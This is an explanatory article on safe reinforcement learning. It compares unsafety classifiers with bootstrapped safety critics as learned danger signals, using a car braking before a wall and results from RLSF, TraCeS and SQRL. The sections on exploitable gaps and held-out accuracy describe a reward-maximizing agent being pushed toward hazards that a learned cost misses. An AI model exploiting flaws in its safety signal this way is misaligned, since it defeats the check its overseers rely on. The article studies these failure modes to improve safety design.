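# Immediate-danger classifiers and bootstrapped safety critics as learned cost signals in safe reinforcement learning

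## Two learned signals of danger and what each one measures

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Safe reinforcement learning adds the requirement that the agent avoid some harm, either while it learns or once it is in use. Engineers often cannot state that harm as a formula. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, pointed out that people easily recognise a robot that has fallen over, but that a formal rule for such outcomes is hard to write and may get in the way of learning. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, gave the example of a self-driving car, whose rule would have to cover aggressive lane changes, risky overtakes and the movements of every other vehicle. In such cases researchers train a model to signal danger and use that signal to steer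 the agent.

The two main kinds of model are unsafety classifiers and safety critics. An unsafety classifier learns from labelled examples to tell whether the current or next state is a failure state, in which the harm has already happened (the car has hit something, the cup has spilled). A safety critic predicts, for a given state and action, the probability of failure at any time from then on. It learns partly from its own predictions, a method called bootstrapping or temporal-difference learning.

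Engineers can check a classifier's output against a record of events, one state at a time. A critic's output is closer to what prevention requires, because an agent must act well before a collision to avoid it. A critic's output is also harder to check, because a single recorded run shows only whether a failure followed, not how likely it was, and training can add errors. The choice between the two depends on how early a warning must come, how a classifier's mistakes affect a critic, what errors bootstrapping introduces, and how easily a reward-seeking agent can exploit each signal.

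### The agent and its limit

At each time step the agent is in a state *s*, which contains the information about the situation that affects what happens next. It takes an action *a*, receives a reward *r* and moves to a next state *s′*, sometimes partly by chance. Its policy, π, assigns to each state an action or a probability distribution over actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) introduces this standard notation to newcomers.

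In this example, a car that cannot steer is driving straight towards a wall at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The state is the car's distance from the wall and its speed. Every 0.1 seconds, the agent can brake, hold its speed or accelerate. Braking slows the car by 5 m/s every second, and the agent earns more reward the faster the car goes.

The agent aims to maximize the sum of its rewards over time, with a reward *t* steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) interpret 1 − γ as the chance that the run stops at each step, which makes the average run 1/(1 − γ) steps long. With γ = 0.99, the average is 100 steps, or ten seconds of driving at ten steps per second.

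A constrained agent has a second sum to watch. Each step carries a cost *c* as well as a reward, and the agent must solve:

maximize E[Σ γ^t r_t] subject to E[Σ γ^t c_t] ≤ limit

Here E is the average over all random outcomes. The limit may be zero, or it may allow some harm. Chirra and colleagues tested both settings. In one navigation task, where each collision had a cost of 1, they allowed a total cost of 40 over an episode (one complete run) of 1,000 steps.

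### Failure labels, classifiers and doomed states

The simplest cost is a failure label, c(s), which equals 1 if *s* is a failure state and 0 otherwise. An unsafety classifier is trained to predict this label from what the agent can observe, such as camera images. Its output is usually a number between 0 and 1, and the designer picks a cut-off. Chirra and colleagues used 0.5.

Some designers label the next state instead of the present one. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, trained a classifier this way as a baseline for a simulated driving task. They followed the pattern of Llama Guard, a language-model classifier for unsafe text, and labeled each state-action pair by whether the next state was a failure state. This label depends on the action as well as the state, and it gives one step of warning.

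Looking one step ahead gives the car very little warning. The present-state label turns on at the wall. At 20 m/s the car covers 2 m per step, so the one-step label turns on 2 m before the wall. If the car brakes fully from exactly 2 m, it finishes that step 2.5 cm short of the wall and then hits it at about 19.5 m/s. The one-step label therefore marks holding speed as unsafe and braking as safe, although both end in a crash.

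The car needs a much longer distance to stop. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (2026) uses v²/(2b) as the stopping distance for a vehicle in front of a wall, where *v* is its speed and *b* its deceleration under full braking. At 20 m/s and 5 m/s², this is 40 m. A car closer than that at 20 m/s is in a doomed state, meaning one that is not yet a failure state but from which no available action avoids failure. At constant speed, the last chance to brake in time comes 20 steps before impact, and the one-step label stays off for 19 of those steps.

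Whether a state is doomed depends on the car's speed, its distance from the wall and the strength of its brakes. At 30 m from the wall, the car is doomed if it is travelling at 20 m/s but safe at 10 m/s, where it needs only 10 m to stop. Brakes that manage only 4 m/s² would move the boundary at 20 m/s from 40 m to 50 m. This is why people can usually list the failure states but not the doomed ones. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, asked the engineer to specify only the failure states, arguing that anything more would require knowledge of how the system moves.

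A doomed state can also be more than 20 steps from failure. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) assigns each doomed state the number of steps within which failure is certain under any control. For the car at 39 m, that number is 34, because even with full braking it reaches the wall after 3.4 seconds, still moving at 3 m/s. Thomas and colleagues concluded that a driver never has to look further ahead than the time it takes to stop, which for this car is four seconds, or 40 steps.

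Thomas and colleagues call states from which failure is unavoidable "irrecoverable", as does *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024), which gives the example of a car at 80 km/h one metre from the curb. Eisele and colleagues call them "unviable", a term that also covers the failure states themselves. They warn that authors use "safe states" inconsistently, sometimes for every state that is not a failure state and sometimes only for states from which the agent can stay out of failure. A car sliding back down a slope too steep for its engine is safe only in the looser sense, and a classifier and a critic differ on exactly such states. When a paper reports that a model recognises unsafe states, the reader therefore has to find out which sense applies.

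### The critic's backup

A backup is the formula that computes the training target for one step from the current label and the next prediction. For a safety critic Q, Srinivasan and colleagues used the following one, as did Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*:

Q(s,a) = c(s) + (1 − c(s)) γ E[Q(s′,a′)]

The term c(s) is the failure label of the current state. If it equals 1, failure has happened and the value is 1. If it equals 0, the value is the critic's prediction for the next state *s′* and the action *a′* that the policy takes there, averaged over the possible outcomes and multiplied by γ. In training, the algorithm samples recorded steps, computes the right-hand side for each and adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between the two sides. Both teams took the next-step prediction from a delayed copy of the critic so that the target would not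 shift with every adjustment.

Suppose the car's policy is to hold its speed. The value is 1 at the wall, γ one step before it, at 2 m, and γ² one step before that. Repeated updates spread the collision's effect on the value back to earlier positions on the road. With γ = 0.99, the value at 40 m settles at 0.99^20, or about 0.82, where the one-step label is still 0. Srinivasan and colleagues say they trained a critic because supervised learning with a classifier would only estimate the labels for a single time step.

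The factor 1 − c(s) expresses the assumption that the episode ends at failure. Without it, a crashed car would keep incurring a cost of 1 at every step it spent against the wall, and the total could reach 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. With it, the value never exceeds 1 and can be read as a discounted probability of failure. Thananjeyan and colleagues note that when γ = 1, this is the probability of ever failing. The assumption often matches practice, since somebody has to pick up a fallen robot before it can continue. The factor is also useful when episodes continue after failure. The driving benchmark *SafeRL-Kit* (2022) let them do so but kept the factor, because it caps the critic's value and removes a source of overestimation.

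The action *a′* in this backup comes from a particular policy, so the critic measures how likely *that policy* is to fail, whereas a doomed state leads to failure under every policy. For a car that always holds its speed, the value at 100 m is 0.99^50, about 0.61, although the agent could stop with 60 m to spare. For a car that always brakes in time, the value at the same spot is 0. Srinivasan and colleagues found that if the training data include an early, reckless policy, even a cautious action can look dangerous because reckless ones follow it. They therefore trained the critic on the behaviour of a policy that the critic itself restrains. Reachability analysis, a branch of control theory, instead estimates how well the best possible policy could do, using a worst-case backup that keeps the lowest safety margin met along the way rather than adding up costs. This requires a margin function,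 which gives each state a number whose sign shows whether it is a failure state and whose size ideally shows how near failure is. In a simulated shopping task, Pandya and colleagues used the budget minus the total in the cart as the margin.

### Three choices that papers often run together

Comparisons of classifiers with critics tend to mix up three choices that designers can make separately: where the failure labels come from, which component predicts future failures, and how the agent uses the signal.

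Labels may come from a sensor or its simulated equivalent, from people, or from another model. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a small network, a cost head, to predict labels taken from an audit of contacts in simulated robot tasks. Chirra and colleagues designed their method for a human evaluator who watches a run in segments and marks a segment as unsafe if it contains any unsafe state. In their experiments, however, a script that used the true cost did the marking. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) also simulated its human preferences, so neither result shows how such a method handles the noise of real human judgement. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used one language model to condense a written rule and a second to compare it with a text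 description of the agent's situation. If the two were similar enough, the cost was 1.

Predicting future danger is a separate task from labelling immediate danger. A critic can do it, as in Recovery RL, and so can a planner or a learned simulator. Thomas and colleagues trained a model of the dynamics, ran it forward ten steps at a time and penalised runs that ended in failure. *Failure-Aware RL* (2026) compares the two options in an experiment that replaces a critic based on a world model (a learned simulator that predicts the next internal state from the current one and an action) with Recovery RL's bootstrapped critic. Pandya and colleagues' one-step baseline does not predict future danger. A classifier can also do so if its labels cover future steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) describes a model, trained with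 a classification loss among other terms, that predicts the probability of staying safe over the next H steps. The paper calls it a critic, but it falls somewhere between an immediate-danger classifier and a bootstrapped critic.

The source of the labels can be chosen independently of the lookahead. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) uses a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to classify whether a scene shows a failure. It converts the result into a positive or negative constant that a reachability critic can use as its margin function. *ShieldVLA* (2026) does something similar for robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into movements.

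*MESA* (Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) names the two main uses of the signal. The signal can act as a cost in training, so that the agent learns to avoid what it marks as dangerous. It can also drive a safety filter, a runtime check that replaces a proposed action with a fallback when the signal is too high. Thananjeyan and colleagues used a filter in which one policy pursues the task and a second, trained to lower the critic's value, takes over whenever the critic's estimate passes a threshold. Srinivasan and colleagues used their critic for both purposes.

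| Work | Source of failure labels | What looks ahead | Use of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srinivasan and colleagues | Failure indicator in the environment | Bootstrapped critic | Training constraint and filter |
| Thananjeyan and colleagues | Recorded violations | Bootstrapped critic | Filter |
| Lou and colleagues | Language models | Bootstrapped cost critic | Training cost |
| Chirra and colleagues | Evaluator's feedback, through a classifier | Cost critic | Training cost |
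| *SafeDojo* | Simulated contacts, through a cost head | World model | Training cost |
| Thomas and colleagues | Engineer's list of failure states | Learned dynamics model, with a critic | Penalty in training |
| Pandya and colleagues, baseline | Simulated next state | Nothing | Filter |
| *ShieldVLA* | Vision-language model's scores | Reachability critic | Gate on training |

In the rows for Lou and Chirra, the same system uses both a classifier's output and a critic. This is usual when a constrained agent trains on a learned cost, because the agent needs an estimate of the costs that will follow its present action, and the common algorithms fit a cost critic to estimate them. Lou and colleagues trained their critic by bootstrapping, using the predicted cost at each step plus the discounted prediction for the next step as the target. (Their formula lacks the factor 1 − c, so it counts repeated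 violations and does not yield a probability.) Chirra and colleagues passed their classifier's predictions to PPO-Lagrangian, a standard algorithm for constrained agents, and their training settings include a cost critic.

A safety critic bootstraps whether its costs come from a classifier or from recorded collisions, so the choice is often not between a classifier and a critic. The two designs differ in where learning errors enter. When the cost comes from a classifier, the classifier's mistakes go into the critic's training targets, and the critic adds its own. Recorded collisions give the targets correct labels to start from, so only the critic introduces errors. Bootstrapping is absent only when a classifier works by itself, typically as a filter.

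### Missed hazards, false alarms and exploitable gaps

Either signal can produce a missed hazard (a false negative), where it scores a dangerous state or action as safe, or a false alarm (a false positive), where it scores a safe one as dangerous.

Whether an output counts as an error depends on the standard. In the doomed state 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s, a one-step classifier that outputs 0 matches its label but misses a certain crash. A reported accuracy of 99% on the labels may therefore be a poor measure of how well the classifier detects danger. The critic has the opposite problem, because its 0.61 at 100 m is correct for a car that never brakes but is a false alarm if the question is whether the car can still be saved.

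The way people collect labels can bias a classifier toward one kind of error. Chirra and colleagues gave every state in an unsafe segment the segment's label, so safe states that appeared mostly in such segments were classified as unsafe. With enough feedback to cover every state, this procedure produces false alarms but no missed hazards, so a policy that stays within the limit on the learned cost also stays within the limit on the true cost.

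Some missed hazards matter much more than others to an agent that maximizes reward. An exploitable gap is a missed hazard that the policy can reach and that yields more reward than the safe alternatives. Suppose a classifier trained on concrete walls scores a glass wall as open road. The mistake is harmless if the car cannot reach the wall, and if the wall is on a slow detour, an agent rewarded for speed has no reason to go there. But if the road to the wall looks like a shortcut, and the agent gains more reward on the way than it loses in the crash, training will push the agent towards the wall, and the classifier will keep scoring the road as safe until the car hits it.

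## The case for a classifier of immediate danger

One argument for an unsafety classifier is that most people can recognise a failure when they see one, and yes-or-no labels are easy to collect. Chirra and colleagues asked for binary labels partly because people give numerical scores less consistently. The network then learns by ordinary supervised learning to predict the probability that a state is unsafe. Because training does not use bootstrapping, a wrong label for one state does not spread to earlier states. Engineers can also test the classifier on labels held out from training. Whether a car has hit a wall does not depend on which agent was driving, so a classifier trained with one agent should also work for another.

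In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) built an early system of this kind. A person watched an agent learn Atari games and blocked any action that was about to cause what the team had defined as a catastrophe. A classifier called the Blocker learned to imitate those decisions and took over once it did well on held-out examples. In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen. About four hours of watching produced 120 examples, and the Blocker then stopped every further attempt. It also did so for agents not used in its training, including one that had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The team gave another agent a large penalty for each catastrophe but did not block it. That agent never entirely stopped causing catastrophes, apparently because its network kept forgetting the penalty.

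The team chose only catastrophes that the agent could avoid by changing course at the last moment. A Pong paddle can reverse almost immediately, whereas the car in the earlier example needs 40 m to stop. The case for a classifier is therefore strongest when the agent can still avoid the catastrophe after a late warning.

Mistakes in a classifier are also comparatively easy to trace. In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, the death rate was 0.002 per frame with an early Blocker and 0.005 with no oversight. The team spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker, and the rate fell to 0.0001. A critic's mistakes can't be corrected this way, because nobody can look at a frame and see that its value should have been 0.3 instead of 0.6.

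Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) turned this kind of checking into a formal acceptance test in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*. Their recorded data contained almost no failures, so a language model wrote the cost function from a plain description of the constraint. The function had to mark every recorded unsafe sample as unsafe, and the share of safe data it marked as unsafe had to fall within a preset range. If it failed either check, the language model received the results and tried again. The two checks measure missed hazards and false alarms separately, before any agent trains on the signal. The check for missed hazards is weak, however, because the team allowed for at most 100 unsafe samples. A function that misses 3% of hazards would pass a check on 100 independent samples about one time in twenty.

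### From labelled segments to single states

Labelling every state of a long run is tedious, so Chirra and colleagues designed Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF) to need fewer judgements. It alternates between collecting runs with the current policy and updating both the cost classifier and the policy. The evaluator judges each run in segments of *k* steps and labels a segment unsafe if any state in it is unsafe. The team rejected looser rules, such as counting the unsafe states or relying on the evaluator's overall impression, because it expected people to apply them inconsistently.

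The classifier has to work out from these verdicts which states were to blame. Let p(s,a) be its estimate of the probability that a state-action pair is safe. A segment is safe only if every step in it is, so the estimate for the whole segment is a product:

P = p(s₁,a₁) × p(s₂,a₂) × … × p(s_k,a_k)

The standard way to fit such a model is to minimize −log P for each safe segment and −log(1 − P) for each unsafe one, where P is the product of the per-state safety probabilities. This fails over long segments. If the classifier gives every state a safety probability of 0.99, P is about 0.007 after 500 steps, and if it gives every state 0.5, as an untrained network might, P is around 10^−150. The model then already predicts "unsafe" with near certainty, so an unsafe segment produces almost no correction, even though the estimates don't distinguish the state responsible from the others. If every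 estimate is instead very close to 1, then 1 − P is close to 0, and the gradient for an unsafe segment, which contains the factor 1/(1 − P), becomes enormous. When Chirra and colleagues trained on this loss for a few steps, the gradients vanished or exploded.

Their remedy is a surrogate loss, a substitute that is easier to minimize. For unsafe segments it replaces 1 − P with another product:

(1 − p(s₁,a₁)) × (1 − p(s₂,a₂)) × … × (1 − p(s_k,a_k))

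The surrogate loss replaces the probability that at least one step in an unsafe segment was unsafe with the probability that all of them were. This is wrong for most unsafe segments, but the new probability is a product over steps, and its logarithm is a sum, so the loss splits into a separate term for each step. Training becomes ordinary classification of single states, in which each state inherits the label of its segment. The surrogate is never smaller than the original loss, so minimizing it lowers an upper bound on the original.

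The solution has a simple form. Let d_g be how often a state-action pair appears in safe segments and d_b how often it appears in unsafe ones. The surrogate is lowest when

p(s,a) = d_g / (d_g + d_b)

RLSF assigns a cost of 1 when this estimate is below 1/2, meaning the pair has appeared more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. Suppose the evaluator labels whole runs of the car, and 100 of them pass through the point 60 m from the wall at 20 m/s. From there, the car can still stop 20 m short of the wall. But if the agent drives badly and 70 of the runs end in a crash, the estimate is 0.3 and this safe state gets a cost of 1. A state in which the car is touching the wall never appears in a safe run, so its estimate is 0 and its cost is always 1.

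The errors therefore all make the learned cost too high. Chirra and colleagues proved that a policy's learned cost exceeds its true cost by the discounted number of visits it makes to safe states that appear mostly in unsafe segments. RLSF's guarantee on the true cost depends on this result. More data or shorter segments should reduce the excess, but only labels for single states are certain to remove it.

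The proof assumes that the feedback covers every state-action pair. For a pair that no evaluator has seen, the formula divides zero by zero. A robot with continuous positions and speeds has infinitely many such pairs. The network classifies them by how similar their states are to earlier ones, and it can mistake safe pairs for unsafe ones or the reverse. To reduce this problem, RLSF groups similar states into cells and requests labels for a run only if enough of its states fall into cells that no labelled run has visited. With the same number of labelled runs, about 2,000, this worked better than choosing runs at random or by the classifier's uncertainty.

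### What the experiments measured

Chirra and colleagues compared RLSF with SIM, which imitates good runs and steers away from bad ones, and with a SIM variant that handles reward and safety separately. Both methods had labels for every run, roughly ten times as many as RLSF used. As a ceiling, they reported the best run of PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost. The table gives results for five of the eleven benchmark tasks. Violations are the percentage of steps that broke the constraint, except in the two tasks with a limit, where they are the total cost of an episode.

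| Task | Steps per label | True cost known, best run | RLSF | SIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 500 | return 45.3, violations 0.4% | 36.4, 1.9% | 22.3, 35.2% |
| Car Circle | 500 | 14.3, 0.84% | 9.4, 0.54% | 6.3, 4.5% |
| Walker2d | 1,000 | 2,947, 0.16% | 2,783, 0.05% | 993, 0% |
| Point Goal (limit 40) | 1 | 26.2, cost 34.2 | 24.7, cost 35.1 | 10.9, cost 52.8 |
| Car Push (limit 35) | 1 | 3.1, cost 20.5 | 1.5, cost 27.7 | 1.6, cost 36.6 |

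RLSF reached about 80% or more of the ceiling's return in seven of the eleven tasks. With a single label per run, it learned to walk under a speed limit almost as well as an agent that knew the cost. In Car Circle, it overestimated the cost, so it committed few violations but earned only two-thirds of the ceiling's return. Raising the cost limit slightly to compensate improved the return, but nobody can know in advance how far the limit can safely rise.

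Labelling takes little effort only in some tasks, as the "steps per label" column shows. In the Goal and Push tasks and in three driving scenarios, the team labelled every state individually, so the surrogate loss was unnecessary. Contact with the small obstacles in Goal and Push is too brief to identify from the label on a long segment, and an untrained driver is so unsafe that every long segment would have counted as unsafe. In Point Goal, longer segments made the classifier overstate the cost considerably and hurt performance. Point Circle needed about 890 labels, one per run, while Point Goal needed about 7.9 million, one for each of the 1,000 steps in about 7,900 runs. A script supplied the labels. At the 0.8 seconds per frame that Saunders and colleagues measured for their human overseer, labelling Point Goal would take 73 days without a break.

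### Later work on learned costs

Research since 2025 has confirmed that RLSF tends to be overcautious. In a Goal task with a cost limit of 20, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* reports that RLSF used less than half of its allowance, with a cost of 8.20, and earned a return of 5.78, against 23.50 for an agent with the true cost. The paper attributes this to segment labels, which led RLSF to overstate costs. That would also explain why Chirra and colleagues, who used single-state labels for Goal, got good results there. A second baseline, which learned costs from comparisons between pairs of runs using the standard Bradley-Terry model of preferences, exceeded the limit, with a return of 24.26 and a cost of 26.97.

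*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) returned to the product that RLSF had abandoned. Its network keeps a summary of the run so far and outputs, for each step, the factor by which that step reduces the chance that the run is still acceptable. A step that often occurs in acceptable runs can keep a factor near 1 even in a bad run, whereas RLSF would give it the run's label. To keep training stable, the method works with logarithms, sets a minimum for each factor and uses a label every 20 steps in the longer tasks. Its average cost stayed below the limit in each of eight tasks with a limit of 25, although the method was not given the limit. RLSF's average cost was less than a quarter of the limit in five of them. TraCeS earned more reward than RLSF in six tasks and less in two.

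In the same comparison, RLSF exceeded the limit on one task, Car Circle, with an average cost of 33.8 and a very large spread between runs. Its guarantee did not apply because the evaluator used a different labelling rule. Low and colleagues labelled a stretch of a run as acceptable until the accumulated cost reached the limit, so "safe" stretches could contain a few unsafe states. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) uses a similar rule and scales the limit to the length of the segment. If a task allows 25 collisions in 1,000 steps, a 100-step segment with two collisions is labelled safe. Under such rules, d_g is no longer zero for a failure state, and the surrogate can miss hazards as well as raise false alarms. The one-sided error that Chirra and colleagues proved therefore depends on the labelling rule as much as on the loss.

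Low and colleagues also ran one of the few tests with a human evaluator, who marked whether a simulated running robot fell within 150 steps. Each method learned from 100 labelled runs. The robot stayed up in 66.7% of test runs with TraCeS and 50.0% with RLSF. With only 30 test runs per method, the ranking is uncertain, but both rates are far below what a safety engineer would accept. In other simulations, the effect of wrong labels varied by robot. Flipping 5% of the labels raised a hopping robot's cost from 18.0 to 33.9, while a four-legged robot's cost stayed under the limit of 25 even with 20% flipped.

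The easiest label to collect is a supervisor's decision to stop a run at the first unsafe step. Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, trained a classifier on such stops in simulated highway driving and robot-arm tasks. It summed two predictions, one for whether a state-action pair belonged to any unsafe run and one for whether it was the stopping point. Policies trained with the classifier broke the constraint more often than policies trained with the team's own method, which predicts the outcome from the run so far and scores each step by the change in that prediction. The classifier's danger signal was strong near the stop and faded quickly with distance from it, and its policies' violations rose more sharply when the team shifted or flipped the labels. The team designed this classifier as a baseline, so the result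 is stronger evidence about learning from stops than about classifiers trained on carefully labelled states.

### Held-out accuracy and the states a policy visits

The argument that immediate-danger classifiers can be audited rests mainly on held-out accuracy, which is weaker evidence than it looks because failures are rare and a classifier can score well while missing them. In the Pong experiment, about one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, so a model that always answered "safe" would have been 99.4% accurate. Saunders and colleagues therefore chose their cut-off to avoid missed hazards and accepted more false alarms.

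Held-out examples also tend to resemble the training examples too closely. In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) pointed out that labels gathered along a run are not independent, although the usual theory of supervised learning assumes they are. Two neighbouring frames of a drive are nearly identical, so if one goes into the training set and the other into the test set, the test mostly measures memorization. Setting aside whole runs avoids this, but those runs still come from the same policies as the training data.

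Held-out accuracy is an average over the states in the data set, but the error rate that matters is an average over the states the policy visits. Suppose one kind of junction makes up 0.1% of the data and the classifier is wrong about all of it but has a held-out accuracy of 99.9%. If the agent later finds a quicker route and spends a fifth of its time at such junctions, the same classifier will be wrong a fifth of the time. This can happen by accident, but it will happen systematically if the policy gains reward from the classifier's mistakes.

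Experiments show that a classifier can become less reliable when the agent reaches unfamiliar states. Chirra and colleagues found that their classifier was less accurate on runs with many new states than on familiar ones. Saunders and colleagues warned that training their Blocker was not a standard classification task, because the states the agent visits change as it learns. In Road Runner, an early Blocker kept deaths rare for 16 million frames, until the agent began to use a part of the screen that looked unlike the training examples. Low and colleagues measured held-out accuracies of 89% to 97% before policy training began and stated that accuracy was not the main indicator of safety.

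A classifier can sort every run correctly and still mislead an agent whose limit applies to average cost. If nine of ten runs have no collisions and the tenth has 300, the average cost is 30, above a limit of 20. A model that assigns the tenth run a cost of 100 and the others 0 puts every run on the correct side of the limit, but its average is 10, so the agent appears to comply. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* argues that such underestimates are common because one collision often leads to others and true costs have a long tail. The paper notes that most studies judge cost models by prediction accuracy alone.

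### The label and the data

The label itself does not depend on the policy, which is useful in practice. Chirra and colleagues trained a classifier with a simple simulated robot, then used it without further feedback to train a robot that is harder to control. They left the first robot's own speed and acceleration out of the classifier's inputs so that only information about the task carried over. In the Circle task, the second robot broke the constraint in 0.18% of steps, compared with 0.63% when trained with the true cost, but its return was about a quarter lower.

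Even the true label is independent of the policy only if the classifier's inputs contain everything that determines the label. Ramakrishnan and colleagues gave the example of a driving agent whose inputs cannot distinguish an ambulance from an ordinary vehicle. Driving on is acceptable near an ordinary vehicle but not near an ambulance. No number of "safe" labels for that input proves it safe, and the number of "unsafe" labels depends on where and when the agent drives.

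The training data depend much more on the policy. The car's state 60 m from the wall received a cost of 1 because 70 of 100 runs through it had crashed. If the agent improves and only 10 of the next 100 runs crash, the totals become 120 safe and 80 unsafe, the estimated probability of safety rises to 0.6 and the cost drops to 0. This happens even though the road, the car and the brakes are the same.

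Those next 100 runs may also never happen, because once the classifier assigns a cost to the approach, the agent tends to avoid it and the evaluator receives no new runs that could correct the mistake. Chirra and colleagues described this loop after finding that agents became too cautious when the system discarded older feedback. Overstated costs therefore persist, while the evaluator can correct understated ones as long as labelling continues, because the agent still visits those places.

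If labelling stops, the understated costs also go uncorrected. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* compares a cost model trained once on recorded data with one that also received labels for the agent's new runs. Against a limit of 20, the agent using the first model ended at a cost of 22.70 and the agent using the second at 18.50. An agent with the true cost ended at 20.70, so the model trained only once added a modest 2.00 in the unsafe direction.

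Collecting labelled catastrophes takes longer as the agent gets safer. The Pong agent soon learned to avoid most catastrophes, and the ratio of observations to catastrophes rose from 166 to about 100,000. Saunders and colleagues calculated that at this rate, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days instead of four hours.

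## The case for a critic of future failure

Supporters of safety critics also start from the rarity of failures. When an agent causes a catastrophe once in 100,000 steps, a classifier gains one example of danger, whereas a critic also learns from the steps that led up to it. Their main argument is that an agent needs an estimate of which actions lead to harm in order to choose between them, and a label on the present or next state does not provide one.

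At 41 m from the wall and 20 m/s, the car in the earlier example can still brake and stop 1 m short. If it holds its speed for one more step, it reaches 39 m and can no longer avoid the crash. A one-step label is 0 for both actions, but an exact critic distinguishes them while the car can still stop. For a policy that brakes fully from the next step on, with a discount factor of 0.99, the critic gives 0 for braking and 0.99^35, or about 0.70, for holding speed, because the crash follows 35 steps later.

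Bootstrapping produces these values from ordinary failure labels. Each update needs only one transition (a recorded state, action, label and next state), so the algorithm can combine fragments of different runs. Suppose one recording shows the car holding its speed from 60 m to 42 m and then ends, while another shows a car holding its speed from 42 m until it hits the wall. For a policy that always holds its speed, repeated backups use the second recording to raise the value at 42 m to 0.81, then use the first to raise the value at 60 m to 0.74. A method that labelled each recording by its outcome would count the first one as safe.

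### SQRL: pre-training, masking and fine-tuning

Srinivasan and colleagues built the best-known early version of this idea, Safety Q-functions for Reinforcement Learning (SQRL). In pre-training, the agent practises an easier task in a setting where failures do little harm, such as a simulator. In fine-tuning, it learns a harder task where failures matter, and the pre-trained critic restricts its actions.

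The team pre-trained the agent with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that rewards varied actions as well as progress on the task. The variety matters because the critic can learn only about dangers that appear in its data.

The critic restrains the agent through a mask, which blocks every action whose predicted risk is above a threshold ε. If π is the original policy, the masked policy π̄ is:

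π̄(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) if Q(s,a) ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise

The sign ∝ means that the remaining actions keep their relative probabilities. In practice, the program draws a batch of candidate actions from the policy, discards those above the threshold and picks one of the others. If every candidate is above the threshold, it takes the one with the lowest value. In the experiments, these actions usually steadied the robot but left it little chance of further reward in that episode. During pre-training, the program favours candidates just below the threshold, since their outcomes best show whether the boundary is in the right place.

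The team trained the critic on runs of this masked policy to limit the influence of reckless data. This makes the definition circular, since the mask depends on the critic and the critic's correct values depend on the mask. Early in training, the critic rated most actions as dangerous, so the mask rejected many that were safe and useful. The team therefore kept collecting runs with the masked policy but took the next action *a′* in the backup from the unmasked policy. The resulting critic estimates the risk of taking an action and then continuing without the mask. Blocking a policy's riskiest actions cannot raise its failure rate, so this estimate, if accurate, overstates the masked policy's risk.

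In fine-tuning, the policy maximizes the new task's reward plus a term for safety:

ν (ε − Q(s,a))

ν is a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that training adjusts. It rises while the predicted risk is above ε and falls while the risk is below ε. The mask already blocks dangerous actions, and the penalty trains the policy to stop proposing them.

### The four assumptions of SQRL's safety result

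Srinivasan and colleagues proved that every policy the agent goes through during fine-tuning keeps its discounted probability of failure below ε. The proof rests on four assumptions:

1. The critic gives the true discounted failure probability for every state and action that the agent experiences.
2. An action that can cause failure at the next step does so with a probability greater than ε.
3. The pre-training data cover the states and actions that occur during fine-tuning.
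4. In every state that is not a failure state, some action has a chance of leading to another such state.

The result depends mostly on the critic being exact. If the critic's values are correct, masking every action it values above ε keeps the risk below ε almost by definition. We can therefore infer little from it about how safe an agent is with a learned critic, whose values contain errors.

The coverage assumption is also hard to meet because fine-tuning is meant to teach something new. A robot that has practised walking at 0.3 m/s will reach unfamiliar states when it learns to walk at 0.4 m/s. The team named such inputs as a problem for future work.

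The fourth assumption rules out the situation in which a critic is most useful. In a system without randomness, if every non-failure state has an action that leads to another non-failure state, the agent can avoid failure forever, so there are no doomed states. An exact one-step classifier would then be enough to keep the agent safe, because it could block each action that causes failure immediately. The car violates the assumption because every action ends in a crash when it is 2.5 cm from the wall at 19.5 m/s. In a random system, the assumption is too weak. An action with a 1% chance of avoiding failure satisfies it, but an exact critic would normally reject that action.

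The bound also applies to the *discounted* probability of failure. With the default discount factor of 0.7 and threshold of 0.1, an action that makes failure certain seven steps later has a value of 0.08, so the mask allows it.

### What SQRL achieved in simulation

Srinivasan and colleagues did not rely on these assumptions in their experiments, which are better evidence for the method than the proof is. They tested the method on three simulated tasks and counted failures during fine-tuning.

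In the first task, an agent had to reach a goal beyond two lava pits. It could cross a narrow bridge between them, where random disturbances might push it in, or take a longer way round. With SQRL, it fell in about 1% of the time while learning. In the second task, a four-legged robot learned to walk faster than it had in pre-training. With SQRL, it fell about 5% of the time, roughly a third of the rate for SAC without a safety critic. In the third, a robot hand with 24 joints turned a cube further than it had practised. SQRL dropped the cube least often of the methods tested, but unconstrained SAC was better at turning it.

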